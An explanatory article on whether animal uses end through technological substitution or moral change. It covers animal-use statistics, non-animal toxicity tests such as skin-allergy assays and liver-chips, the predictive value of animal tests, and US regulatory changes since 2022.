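# Technological substitution and the end of animal use

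## What does it mean for technology to end a use of animals?

People use animals for food, labour, clothing, medicine and experiments. Some uses have shrunk or disappeared because people came to think them wrong, and others because a machine or a manufactured product did the same job for less money. The oldest clear statement of the idea that tools could end servitude is in Aristotle's *Politics*, book I, chapter 4. Aristotle describes a household's property as a collection of instruments for living, including the slave, an "animated instrument". He then imagines that every tool could do its work on command, or by anticipating its master's wishes, like the statues of Daedalus and the self-moving tripods of the god Vulcan in legend. Shuttles would then weave and lyres play by themselves, "nor would the architect want servants, or the master slaves" ("want" here means "need").

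Aristotle held that some people are slaves by nature. He used the supposition to explain why a household needs slaves, since shuttles do not weave by themselves, and did not intend it as a criticism of slavery. He does not consider in the passage what a master might owe a slave or what would happen to the slaves if looms ran by themselves.

This matters to people who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Such a system could replace human labour, as Aristotle imagined the shuttle replacing weavers, and could also be more powerful than the people it replaced. There is little evidence on how humans might fare beside it, but some comes from whether the strong have stopped exploiting the weak out of conscience or only once they no longer needed them.

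### Substitution, obsolescence, moral change and exploitation

Substitution means getting the same benefit from something other than an animal, such as a test on cells in a dish, a tractor, or meat grown from cultured cells. A use of animals is obsolete when it is no longer profitable because a substitute does the job better or more cheaply. Substitution can be widespread without making a use obsolete. Dello-Iacovo (2022), in *Longtermism and Animal Farming Trajectories*, an analysis for the research group Sentience Institute, puts the share of plant-based drinks in the milk market at 15% in 2018. Dairy farming was still profitable then, even though many shoppers had switched.

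Moral change is a shift in what people think they owe a being, strong enough that they give up a use that still benefits them. The definition requires them to give up the use because people can easily disapprove of a practice without changing what they do. Dello-Iacovo cites polling in which 49% of Americans supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses, although about 5% of American adults call themselves vegetarian. The research organisation Rethink Priorities later asked about making slaughterhouses illegal and spelled out the reasoning of the policy's supporters. Support was 20% in one study and 16% in another, and fell to 8% among respondents who knew they would have to explain their choice. Moral change may start with such opinions, but they do not yet meet this definition.

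Exploitation is using a being for others' benefit with little or no regard for its own interests. This definition applies to any species, so it covers enslaved people as well as broiler chickens. Using an animal is not exploitative under this definition if the user takes the animal's interests seriously. A use can also end while the disregard behind it remains unchanged.

### Four ways a use can end

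- A substitute makes the use unprofitable, as cars and tractors did with the working horse.
- People forbid the use while it still pays, as Britain did with slavery on what is now the more common view among historians.
- People forbid the use after it has stopped paying, as European regulators came close to doing with the rabbit pyrogen test, a check for fever-causing contamination in medicines.
- The animals run out, which on the sociologist Richard York's account is what finally brought whaling down.

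The rabbit test counts only as "close to" ended because it is still being phased out, both in law and in economics. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals in procedures* (2026) lists pyrogen testing among the areas where laboratories have adopted alternatives, and shows that its use of animals fell by 40.4% between 2018 and 2023. Yet Ärzte gegen Tierversuche, a German campaign group of doctors, had expected a much steeper drop in 2023 than the recorded 7%, because the test was due to be removed from the European Pharmacopoeia, the official rulebook for medicine quality, by 2025. Some laboratories presumably still found the rabbit test convenient.

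### Telling moral change from obsolescence

Moral change ended a use of animals if people stopped when they still had to give something up to do so, and would have stopped even without the substitute. Obsolescence ended it if people gave up nothing by stopping and would have carried on without the substitute.

Whaling shows why both questions are necessary. Whalers who have run out of whales will stop even if no one has invented a replacement for whale oil. They sacrifice nothing, because hunting is no longer profitable, but asking only about the substitute would make it look as if they stopped for moral reasons.

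A use of animals often ends for mixed reasons, as cosmetics testing shows. In the Draize test, a technician applies a product to the eyes of a restrained rabbit to see how badly it irritates them. *How Many Animals Are Used In Research?*, from Faunalytics, a group that supplies data to animal advocates, credits campaigns in the 1980s and afterwards with getting companies to drop the test, and eventually with bans or limits on animal testing for cosmetics in 45 countries. Giving up a familiar test, often under public pressure, placed some burden on companies. It is much less certain that they would have done so with no other way of checking a shampoo. Lawmakers ask far less of an industry when they ban a test that has a replacement, and such bans are the ones that tend to pass.

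The cosmetics case is also mixed because protest helped bring about the substitutes. Some scientists quoted by Faunalytics attribute the worldwide decline in laboratory rabbits to protests that turned biomedical research towards *in vitro* work (on cells and tissues outside a living body). If they are right, moral pressure encouraged alternatives that then made the moral demand easier to meet, so it would be artificial to credit only one of them.

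Substitutes may also change people's moral attitudes toward animals. Dello-Iacovo cites experiments in which eating animal products led people to attribute less of a mind to animals, which suggests that people who eat substitutes might find it easier to take animals seriously. But in a Sentience Institute study, awareness of animal-free food technology seemed to reduce people's opposition to animal farming. That is a single study, and the question is open. As long as either effect is possible, prices and attitudes can influence each other, so a use of animals will rarely end because of technology or moral change alone.

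The test is even harder to apply to history, because half of it concerns a world that never existed. Dello-Iacovo calls this kind of assessment extremely difficult, and an example about light bulbs from the same analysis shows one reason why. Joseph Swan had made a bulb with a carbonised paper filament in 1860, well before Thomas Edison's work in the 1870s, and other inventors were working on similar designs. Without Edison, the world would probably have had a good light bulb a few years later. The same may be true of many substitutes for animals. If so, a world without the substitute could not have lasted long, and an easier question to answer is whether people would have stopped using the animals before the substitute arrived.

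The cost of ending a use is also hard to judge. A use may have become a burden to the public while still enriching its owners, so the answer depends heavily on whose sacrifice is measured. A ban may also come when prices are falling and everybody in the trade already expects the end. Historians can often estimate what an industry earned in the year a law passed, but they can seldom establish whether the legislators who voted for it would have done so if it had cost twice as much.

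The present is not much easier to interpret either. In 2022, Dello-Iacovo had the impression that technology was doing more than social change to end animal farming, but warned that nobody would know until the end was much closer.

### How many animals people use now

Judging by the number of animals killed for food, the end of this use does not look near. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) publishes the basic data, which Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) compiles. The FAO counts land animals individually but records fish by weight. Fishcount, a research project on fish welfare, estimates the number of fish by dividing the recorded tonnage of each species by an estimated average weight for one fish. Romero Waldhorn and Autric (2022) estimated the numbers of shrimps and prawns in *Shrimp*, and Rethink Priorities has compiled figures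 for the main farmed groups, including insects.

| Animals | Estimated number killed per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals, mostly chickens (2024) | 87.9 billion | Faunalytics |
| Farmed fish | 134 billion (86 to 181 billion) | Rethink Priorities |
| Wild-caught fish (average, 2000–2019) | 1.1 to 2.2 trillion | Fishcount |
| Farmed shrimps | 440 billion (300 to 620 billion) | Rethink Priorities |
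| Wild-caught shrimps | about 25 trillion, with a very wide range | Fishcount |
| Farmed insects | 472 billion (51 billion to 2.6 trillion) | Rethink Priorities |

The land animal figure is the most reliable in the table, but it is still too low. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* notes that the FAO total omits deaths during production, such as those of male chicks in the egg industry, and animals for which no data exist. The wild fish estimate is based on recorded landings, so it leaves out fish that crews throw back dead or catch illegally. The insect figure covers only black soldier flies and mealworms, not silkworms, honeybees or crickets.

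Tonnage can be a poor guide to the number of animals used. In 2020, farms produced 7.4 million tonnes of shrimp, compared with a wild catch of 3.1 million tonnes. Yet Fishcount estimates that the wild catch contained around 50 times as many individuals, because most of them were tiny. The paste shrimp *Acetes japonicus* alone accounts for about 19 trillion, with a range of 4 trillion to 55 trillion. It is unsettled whether shrimps and insects can suffer, and therefore how much these totals matter.

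Faunalytics reports that people slaughtered 1.85% more land animals in 2024 than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Rethink Priorities forecasts that farms could kill nearly 6 trillion chickens, fish, shrimps and insects in 2033. Most of the increase would be insects, which producers now sell mainly as pet feed, and the forecast depends heavily on whether insect farms can make money. If the forecast is roughly right, the largest change in animal farming over the decade will be the growth of insect farming, a fairly new use of animals.

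Laboratories use far fewer animals, and governments differ in what they count. In 2023, scientists in the European Union and Norway used 7.97 million animals that had not been used before, 9.6% fewer than in 2018, according to the European Commission. That total excludes animals bred for laboratories but never used. *The fate of surplus laboratory animals* puts the number of these animals killed in the EU in 2017 at 12.6 million, compared with 9.4 million used in experiments. For Great Britain, the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026) records 2.54 million procedures, the fewest since the current law was introduced in 1986. An animal used twice is counted twice, and nearly half of the procedures consisted of creating or breeding genetically altered animals.

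Nobody knows to within tens of millions how many animals laboratories in the United States use. The Animal Welfare Act, the federal law under which laboratories report their animals, does not cover rats and mice bred for research. It also does not cover fish, which the Department of Agriculture tells laboratories to leave out of their reports. Some laboratories report fish anyway. Rise for Animals' *First Look* (2026), a campaign group's tally of 995 facilities' reports for 2025, found 1.9 million animals, more than a million of them fish.

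In *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories by extrapolation*, Carbone (2021) tried to fill the largest gap. Carbone obtained rodent records from 16 large institutions and found that rats and mice made up about 99.3% of their mammals. Applying that share to the 780,070 mammals that laboratories nationwide had reported under the Act gave an estimate of 111.5 million rats and mice a year in 2017–18. The method is reasonable, but the estimate is very sensitive to the share used. A share of 98.6% would have cut it by about half, and 16 large institutions may not be typical of the country.

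The worldwide estimate still being cited is about 190 million animals a year, which Faunalytics repeated in 2026. It is for 2015, and combines official statistics from 37 countries with modeled figures for 142 more, based on how much research each country publishes. It includes animals killed for their tissues and some genetically modified stock; 79.9 million animals were used in procedures. Carbone's estimate for American rats and mice alone is higher than 79.9 million, so either the two estimates count different things or at least one is badly wrong. Even if the total were 190 million, people would kill more than 450 land animals for food for every animal they used in science.

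## How do non-animal tests work, and what can they not yet show?

A laboratory can give up an animal test only if it has another way to answer the same question. Almost anything is poisonous at a high enough dose, so toxicologists usually want to know the dose at which harm begins and the organ it affects first. They also look for harm that takes years to appear, as cancer often does, and for harm to fertility or a fetus.

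For a new drug, the answers help developers set the dose for the first human volunteers. Developers by default apply a tenfold safety factor when they move from animals to people, according to *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026). One animal study can serve several of these purposes. A rat that receives a drug for months absorbs it, breaks it down in the liver, excretes the remains and may mount an immune response, so the study can reveal harm that nobody was looking for. Most substitutes address one narrower question each, so a laboratory usually needs several to replace one animal study. Regulators call these substitutes new approach methodologies (NAMs), a term that also covers methods that only reduce the number of animals used.

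### The main methods

The simplest substitute is a cell assay. A technician adds the substance to human cells at several concentrations and checks for cell death or earlier signs of damage. In one heart assay, researchers turn human stem cells into beating heart muscle and lay it on a grid of electrodes. Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, which can set off a dangerous rhythm called torsades de pointes, and the electrodes detect this delay. *Translating NAM Innovation into Regulatory Practice*, a 2026 presentation by Blinova, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that the assay separated high- and intermediate-risk drugs from low-risk ones with an accuracy of 0.87. Companies have sent the FDA more than 100 studies that use the assay. This harm is easier to test for than most because it arises in one type of cell by a mechanism that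 biologists understand.

Liver cells are harder to work with because many of the genes needed for liver function soon become less active in an ordinary flat culture. It helps to grow the cells in small balls, called spheroids, or in an organ-on-a-chip, a small block of clear polymer with channels that carry fluid past living cells. Different types of cell can sit on either side of a porous membrane in the chip, much as liver cells sit beside blood vessels. Some chips model several connected organs, and *Comparative Analysis of Species-Specific Hepatocyte Function and Drug Effects* notes that these allow researchers to study harm from the by-products formed when the body breaks down a drug.

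Software can also predict toxicity from a chemical's structure, without using cells. Derek Nexus, a commercial program, searches a molecule for fragments that experts associate with harm. The QSAR Toolbox, a free program from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), can find similar chemicals that laboratories have already tested and use their results to predict the new one's toxicity. Machine-learning models learn such patterns from data. In June 2026 the FDA admitted one of these models to the first of three steps towards official qualification. The model compares a new drug's structure with those of older drugs whose risk to the liver is known. The announcement gives no accuracy figures and describes the model as an addition to other evidence.

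A cell assay yields a harmful concentration, but people swallow doses, so toxicologists need a way to convert one into the other. They use a kinetic model, which treats the body as one or more compartments that a substance enters and leaves. With a single compartment of volume V, the concentration C changes according to

V × dC/dt = R − CL × C

where R is the rate at which the substance enters the blood and CL is the clearance, the volume of blood that the body cleans per hour. The concentration stops rising when R = CL × C. If cells suffer harm at 2 milligrams per litre and clearance is 5 litres per hour, a steady intake of 10 milligrams per hour would be harmful. Fuller models give the gut, liver, kidneys and fat their own compartments and join them by blood flow. Clearance can itself come from cells. Rusyn (2025), in *TEX-VAL Consortium*, a presentation on chip testing at Texas A&M University,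 lists a study that combined laboratory measurements with a computer model to predict how fast the kidneys remove PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

### A full example: skin allergy

Skin allergy is one of the areas where non-animal tests are most advanced, largely because scientists know the steps that lead to it. A small molecule binds to proteins in the skin, and skin cells called keratinocytes respond with inflammation. Dendritic cells, which alert the immune system to foreign substances, become active and cause T cells to multiply. The next contact with the same chemical can then produce a rash.

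OECD member countries accept one another's results from tests that follow OECD guidelines. Guideline 497, *Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2021), includes a method called "two out of three", which uses one assay for each of the first three steps.

- The direct peptide reactivity assay uses no cells. A technician mixes the chemical with two short protein fragments and measures how much of them it uses up. An average loss above 6.38% is a positive result.
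- KeratinoSens uses keratinocytes with an added gene for luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. The gene switches on when the cell defends itself against a reactive chemical. A rise of more than 1.5 times is positive, provided that over 70% of the cells remain viable.
- The human cell line activation test, or h-CLAT, uses human cells that stand in for dendritic cells. It measures two surface proteins that increase when the cells become active. The result is positive if CD86 rises above 1.5 times its normal level or CD54 above twice, with over 50% of the cells viable.

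The laboratory runs any two of the assays and stops if they agree. If they disagree, it runs the third and takes the majority result. The procedure uses no expert judgement. Results close to a cut-off could easily have fallen on the other side, so the guideline sets a borderline range for each assay, such as a loss of 4.95% to 8.32% in the peptide assay, and results in that range do not count. Suppose a chemical uses up 12% of the peptides, barely affects luciferase, and raises CD86 to 2.1 times normal in the h-CLAT. It counts as a sensitiser, meaning a cause of allergy, because two of the three results are positive. If CD86 had risen only to 1.6 times normal, with CD54 unchanged, the h-CLAT result would have been borderline and the overall answer inconclusive.

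The animal alternative to this method is the local lymph node assay, in which a technician applies the chemical to the ears of mice and measures how fast immune cells multiply in the nearby lymph nodes. The OECD compared both methods with patch tests on human volunteers.

| Compared with human data | Two out of three | Mouse test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitisers correctly identified (sensitivity) | 42 of 47 (89%) | 44 of 47 (94%) |
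| Non-sensitisers correctly identified (specificity) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Average of the two (balanced accuracy) | 88% | 58% |
| Chemicals with an inconclusive result, left out above | 10 of 65 | none |

The mouse test missed very few sensitisers, but it also flagged most of the harmless chemicals. The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, is the factor by which a positive result should raise the odds that a chemical is a sensitiser. On these figures it is about 7 for the two-out-of-three approach and 1.2 for the mouse test, so a positive result in mice barely raises the odds.

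That comparison rests on only eight or nine harmless chemicals, too few to be decisive. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 8 runs from about 47% to nearly 100%, and the interval for 2 out of 9 from about 3% to 60%, so the two overlap. Leaving out the inconclusive chemicals also makes the new method look more accurate. The OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) gives a balanced accuracy of 83% when they are included. Lhasa Limited's *Generation of novel in chemico in vitro skin sensitisation data* (2023) found that newly generated results from the individual assays generally predicted both human and mouse outcomes less well than the larger published dataset did. The non-animal method still looks at least as good as the mouse test at predicting sensitisation in people, which is enough for a substitute.

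The "two out of three" method has a known weakness with chemicals that become allergens only after reacting with air or with enzymes in the skin. Of the 29 such chemicals in the reference set, it identified 19, missed 4 and gave no clear answer for 6. The structure-based programs missed none of the chemicals for which they made a confident prediction, so combining methods can cover some of the gaps.

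A manufacturer also cannot work out from a yes-or-no answer how much of an ingredient is safe in a shampoo. The 2021 guideline already contained a scoring system that separated strong sensitisers from weaker ones. In 2025 the OECD added SARA-ICE, a statistical model that estimates the dose with a 1% chance of sensitising a person, according to Unilever's *SARA-ICE defined approach added to OECD skin sensitization guideline* (2025). The model draws on human, mouse and cell data for more than 400 chemicals. The US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), whose scientists helped lead the update, calls it the first internationally accepted non-animal method for predicting the degree of a toxic effect.

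### The liver-chip

Liver damage is a harder problem, and a common reason for companies to abandon a drug. The best-known attempt to predict it with a chip is *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology* (Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues, 2022). The team tested 27 drugs on 870 chips from Emulate, the Boston company where Ewart is chief scientific officer. Each chip had human liver cells in an upper channel, and blood-vessel, immune and supporting cells in a lower one. They dosed the chips for up to eight days, at concentrations from a tenth of the peak level in patients' blood to 1,000 times that level. The people who gave the drugs and analysed the results did not know which drug was which.

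The team looked for visible injury, a rise in an enzyme that signals liver damage, and a fall in the production of albumin, a protein that healthy liver cells make. They divided each drug's lowest harmful concentration by its peak concentration in patients and classed the drug as toxic if the ratio fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 50, taken from earlier work on spheroids, the chip test identified 12 of the 15 toxic drugs tested on cells from two donors. The researchers then corrected for the share of each drug that binds to blood proteins, which leaves less of it free to act, and raised the threshold to 375. With these changes, the test identified 13 of the 15 toxic drugs and correctly classed all 3 harmless drugs as safe.

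People usually quote the chips' results at the second threshold, 87% sensitivity and 100% specificity. Ewart and colleagues chose that threshold because it gave the highest sensitivity with no false alarms, so the figures partly reflect how well they fitted the cut-off to these drugs. The same treatment raised the spheroids' sensitivity only to 47%, which suggests that the chips had an advantage. But three harmless drugs are far too few to establish specificity. A test that wrongly flagged half of all harmless drugs would still clear all three one time in eight.

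All the toxic drugs in the study had reached patients after passing animal tests. The chips therefore detected harm that animal tests had missed, but Ewart and colleagues did not test whether they would also detect harm from the drugs that animal tests screen out. The results support adding the chips to animal tests more than replacing those tests. The team estimated that the chips would be worth about $3 billion a year to the drug industry, assuming companies added them to their existing tests.

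Independent testing of other chips gave mixed results. Between 2016 and 2020, Rusyn's centre at Texas A&M tested devices built by academic laboratories. Most worked there, and the centre could mostly replicate the original results. Yet Rusyn judged that most were not ready to test drug safety in practice, and the biggest obstacle was a shortage of human cells that still functioned properly. Rusyn cites chip makers' claims about liver toxicity, including Emulate's, as a reason to "trust, but verify".

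Emulate has meanwhile sought the FDA's official qualification, which would let drug companies use the chip for a defined purpose. The FDA (2024) accepted its initial letter in September 2024 and, according to Blinova, its detailed plan in July 2025. The company submitted its full evidence in August 2026, according to Emulate's *From Organoids to Organ-on-a-Chip*. Results were consistent across three independent laboratories, three donors, and repeat studies months apart, according to the company's description in Medical Design & Development's *Emulate Advances Human Liver-Chip as Drug Development Tool* (2026). This provides some of the verification that Rusyn asked for. But accepting a plan does not mean the FDA has found that the chip works, and by late February 2026 the qualification programme had not yet accepted a full evidence package from anyone.

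Simpler liver models have also improved. *Mechanistically resolved prediction of compound hepatotoxicity using primary human liver spheroids*, a 2026 multicentre study, found very close agreement between sites (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Shinozawa and colleagues tested liver organoids, miniature tissues that organise themselves, on 238 marketed drugs. *Integrated multi-omics, spatial profiling and organoid modeling drive transformative advances* reports that the organoids had a sensitivity of 88.7% and a specificity of 88.9%. Their sensitivity was slightly higher than the liver-chip's, and they were tested on far more drugs.

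### How well animal tests predict harm to people

Substitutes have a lower standard to meet than many people assume, because animal tests miss some of the harm that drugs do to people. In the most cited study, from 2000, Olson and colleagues used the records of 12 companies to collect 221 toxic effects that 150 drugs had caused in people. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, reports that 71% of these effects had also appeared in at least one animal species. Tests in non-rodents alone had shown 63% of them, and tests in rodents alone 43%. Liu and Fan report that agreement was above 80% for effects on the blood, gut and heart, and below 35% for effects on the skin.

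Defenders of animal testing often cite the 71% figure as its accuracy, which *Are animal models predictive for humans?* criticised in 2009. The figure measures only sensitivity. Olson and colleagues started with toxic effects already seen in people and could not count false positives, so a test that gave a toxic result for every drug in every organ would have scored 100%.

Other studies report weaker results for animal tests. For 142 drugs approved in Japan, animal data could have predicted 48% of adverse reactions. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* found that animal data did not accurately predict which toxic effects would appear in early trials of 108 cancer drugs, though the paper cautions that such trials are small and miss rarer effects. *Human Tissue in the Evaluation of Safety and Efficacy of New Medicines* reports that, among substances known to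 damage the human liver, 60% in one database and 49% in another also damaged rodents' livers. Rodent cancer tests, by contrast, tend to produce false positives. In an analysis of drug labels, they picked up 73% of human carcinogens, but only 20% of the drugs that caused cancer in rodents also did so in people.

Researchers disagree more sharply about what it means when animals show no harm, the result that lets a drug into human trials. An industry consortium studied 182 drugs and found that a finding of no harm in animals was correct for people 86% of the time, while a finding of toxicity was correct 43% of the time. Liu and Fan take the first figure to mean that a clean animal study strongly predicts safety. *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests* argues the reverse, citing an analysis of more than 3,000 drugs in which the absence of an effect in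 animals poorly predicted its absence in people.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. If only 14% of drugs caused harm, 86% of the all-clears from a test with no predictive value would still be correct. Comparing the two groups is more informative. Harm followed 43% of the toxic findings and 14% of the clean ones, or about three times as often. The animal results were therefore useful for separating riskier drugs from safer ones, but a drug that looked clean still had about a one in seven chance of harming people.

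Liu and Fan's own study, the largest of its kind, covers 7,565 drugs and uses likelihood ratios partly to avoid this problem. They found 850 kinds of adverse event for which animal and human results were significantly associated. Some effects matched very well, and all 127 drugs that perforated the gut in dogs also did so in people. Infections and psychiatric disorders, however, each made up less than 1% of the animal findings but were much more common in people. The database covers only drugs with recorded adverse events in both animals and humans, and Liu and Fan had to estimate how often an effect was truly absent, because nobody looks for every effect of every drug. Even so, results vary so much between effects that a single figure for the accuracy of animal testing would mean little.

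### Why a 90% failure rate does not measure animal tests

A popular argument that animals are poor models relies on the failure rate of drugs. GEN's *Soon…the First Organ-on-a-Chip Qualified Drug Development Tool*, an advertisement by Emulate, says that 90% of drugs that pass animal studies never win approval. Nahle (2022), in *A proof-of-concept study poised to remodel the drug development process*, quotes a US government research centre's figure of over 95%, but that figure covers the whole process from the choice of a biological target onwards, so it includes projects that never reached a human trial.

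Even the narrower figure does not measure how well animal tests detect harm. Drugs fail in trials because they do not work, because they are unsafe, or because the company drops them for commercial reasons. If every drug that entered trials were safe but nine in ten did not work, the failure rate would be 90% even with a flawless safety test. Drugs that fail because they do not work may count against animal models of disease, but researchers use those models for a different purpose than safety testing, and usually alongside other evidence.

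The failure rate in human trials also leaves out every drug that animal tests stopped. Some of those drugs would have injured volunteers and others would have been good medicines, but nobody knows the proportions because people never took them. To judge the tests, one would need to know how the drugs they rejected would have affected people, as well as what happened with those they passed.

### What the tests still miss, and the problem of proving them

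Most of the successes above concern harm that appears within days in tissue that scientists can grow. Ewart and colleagues dosed their chips for about a week, and by the end several liver genes had become less active in one donor's cells. A standard cancer study in rodents lasts two years, far longer than any cell culture described here. Slow damage to a kidney or a nerve is hard to test for the same reason.

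Immune reactions are also hard to reproduce. Ewart and colleagues left out pemoline, one of the drugs on the industry's recommended list, because it harms the liver through an immune reaction that would probably have required a more complex chip. Whole-body effects are even harder to reproduce, since they can depend on hormones, blood pressure and several organs at once. Chips that connect two or three organs capture a small part of these effects. Wangikar, Cherradi and colleagues state in *A new in vitro rat liver platform capturing biological diversity* (2026) that no validated alternative can yet assess toxicity throughout the body on its own.

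The FDA's programme has accepted an initial proposal for a chip to test for harm to a fetus by modelling the tissue where the fetal membranes meet the womb. The chip is proposed as a follow-up to worrying results from rodents, so the rodent study would still come first.

Better engineering may close some of these gaps, but someone must still show that the new test works, usually by comparing it with the animal test it would replace. The skin-allergy data show that this comparison can make an accurate test look poor. If a new test were right about people every time, but were judged against the mouse results for the same 56 chemicals, it would appear to miss 7 of the 51 chemicals that were positive in mice and to raise false alarms on 3 of the 5 that were negative. Its measured specificity would be 40%, while a test that reproduced the mouse results, including their errors, would score 100%.

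When the OECD used mouse results as the standard, the three skin assays missed fat-soluble chemicals more often than other chemicals. Some of these apparent misses may have been correct results, because the human data suggest that the mouse test's false alarms cluster among fat-soluble chemicals. There are too few human results to be sure.

Software that learns from animal tests can inherit their errors. The OECD notes that programs such as Derek Nexus learned partly from mouse and guinea-pig tests. Derek Nexus had a balanced accuracy of 81% against mouse results but 69% against human ones, and it correctly cleared only 45% of the chemicals that were harmless to people. After removing poor-quality studies, the OECD found the mouse test's classifications highly repeatable, but a repeatable test can still be wrong about people.

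Non-animal tests could be checked against human data instead of animal data, but human data are scarce and often poor. The OECD's experts gathered 2,277 patch-test results from about six decades of research, and about 73% of the reliable ones could not show clearly whether the chemical was a sensitiser. Researchers can test for skin reactions on consenting volunteers, but they cannot ethically expose people to a suspected carcinogen for years, or pregnant women to a chemical that may deform a fetus, to check a cell test. Human evidence is therefore scarcest for the long-term and reproductive studies that are hardest to replace with cells.

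## What has United States law changed, and are fewer animals used?

Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the FDA evidence that the trial is reasonably safe. A liver-chip or cell assay can replace an animal test in that process only if the FDA accepts its results. Since 2022, Congress and several federal agencies have changed the rules on this evidence. The changes do not ban animal testing for drugs, although people sometimes describe them that way.

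### Four legal steps

Lawmakers and regulators can move away from animal tests in four ways, which are easy to confuse.

- They can stop requiring animal tests. A company may then leave them out, but it still has to show in some other way that its product is safe enough.
- They can permit alternatives by agreeing to accept the results of non-animal tests. If a regulator rejects every alternative, dropping the requirement changes nothing.
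- They can prefer alternatives by telling companies to use a non-animal test first wherever a suitable one exists.
- They can forbid animal tests, or forbid the sale of products that companies have tested on animals.

Some American laws give preference to alternatives or forbid animal testing, but not for drugs. Under a 2016 amendment to the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that voluntarily tests an industrial chemical for the government must try any suitable alternative that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has identified before it uses vertebrate animals. California has forbidden the sale of cosmetics newly tested on animals since 2020, with exceptions for some tests that foreign governments demand. Most of the changes to drug testing since 2022 concern whether animal tests are required and whether alternatives are permitted, with some official encouragement to prefer alternatives.

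| Measure | Legal step | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA Modernization Act 2.0 (2022) | Stops requiring animal tests and permits alternatives | In force |
| FDA roadmap (April 2025) | Prefers alternatives, as a policy goal | Not binding |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) limit on animal-only funding calls (2025) | Prefers alternatives in research funding | Agency policy |
| FDA guidance on antibodies, cancer drugs and validation | Permits alternatives and encourages their use | Issued as drafts |
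| FDA Modernization Act 3.0 | Would order the FDA to bring its regulations into line with the 2022 Act | Not law |
| FDA direct final rule (September 2026) | Would bring the regulations into line without a new Act | Not yet in effect |
| House limit on funding for painful research on dogs and cats | Would forbid the funding unless no alternative exists | Proposed in a 2026 spending bill |

### What the 2022 Act changed

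The FDA Modernization Act 2.0 is section 3209 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, a spending law that President Biden signed in December 2022. It made small changes to the law on new drugs and also changed the law on biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines such as antibodies.

| What the law describes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a company submits before human trials | "preclinical tests (including tests on animals)" | "nonclinical tests" |
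| Data a company submits with its plans for a trial | "animal or human studies" | "nonclinical tests or human studies" |
| Evidence for a biosimilar | "animal studies (including the assessment of toxicity)" | "an assessment of toxicity", which may rely on laboratory analysis or human trials |

The Act also defined nonclinical tests to cover tests on cells or tissues, tests of chemical reactions, computer models and tests on living animals. Its list of examples begins with cell-based assays and organ chips and ends with animal tests. A company can therefore still meet the law's requirement with animal data alone. Whatever tests it chooses, the results must still be "adequate to justify the proposed clinical testing", wording that Congress did not change.

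Even the more careful claim, that the Act ended a federal mandate, needs qualifying. Species Unite's *Despite Modernization Act FDA Still Requiring Animal Testing*, a campaign page, dates the mandate to 1938. That year's drug law required companies to show that a drug was safe but did not mention animals. Congress added the words about animals in 1962, in a passage listing conditions that the government "may" impose on human trials. In its regulation, the FDA then asked for studies "involving laboratory animals or in vitro". The agency therefore had some room to accept non-animal evidence before 2022, though its reviewers expected animal data for almost every new drug. The Act removed a legal argument for that expectation but did not require reviewers to stop expecting animal data.

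Congress also did not order the FDA to change its regulations, which companies and reviewers work from in practice. Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) points out that those regulations kept referring to animal studies for almost four years, which suggested to developers that the FDA still expected them.

### From the 2025 roadmap to the 2026 rule

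In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap that aimed to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years. It began with monoclonal antibodies, medicines made to bind one particular target in the body. An antibody designed for a human protein often fails to bind the mouse or dog version, so developers tend to test antibodies on monkeys. According to the roadmap's figures, reported in Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), a typical antibody programme uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each. The animals alone can therefore cost as much as $7.2 million per programme.

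The roadmap also cited a failure rate of over 90% among drugs that look safe and effective in animals. A campaign page, *FDA Moderinzation Act 3.0*, wrongly treats this figure as the error rate of the animal tests.

Other agencies acted in the same year. NIH, the main government funder of medical research, said its calls for proposals could no longer be limited to animal models, though scientists could still propose animal studies. Roll Call's *RFK Jr.’s moves on animal testing spur Capitol Hill action* (2026) describes the policy somewhat more broadly, as an end to new grants that rely solely on animal testing. In November 2025 *Science* reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would wind down its own research on monkeys, which involved about 200 macaques.

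In 2019 EPA's administrator promised that the agency would stop requesting or funding studies on mammals by 2035, apart from exceptions approved case by case. EPA later abandoned the deadline, and in 2025 its new leadership said it would reinstate it. No Act of Congress sets the deadline, so each administration can keep or drop it.

The FDA turned parts of its roadmap into draft guidance, which indicates what the agency is likely to accept but does not bind companies. A December 2025 draft would let developers of many antibodies skip the six-month toxicity study in monkeys. Shorter monkey studies could remain, so this is more a reduction than a replacement. In March 2026 the FDA issued a draft on how to validate NAMs, in which it calls moving away from reliance on animal testing a priority for its drug centre. The agency encourages companies to submit NAM results, especially when these make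 nonclinical studies more predictive, but the draft does not endorse any specific method.

Another draft concerned cancer drugs. According to *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, groups representing drug makers, regulatory professionals and laboratory-animal specialists asked for flexibility over when to rely on animals and when to use other data. Developers seem to welcome being allowed to use alternatives more than being pushed to.

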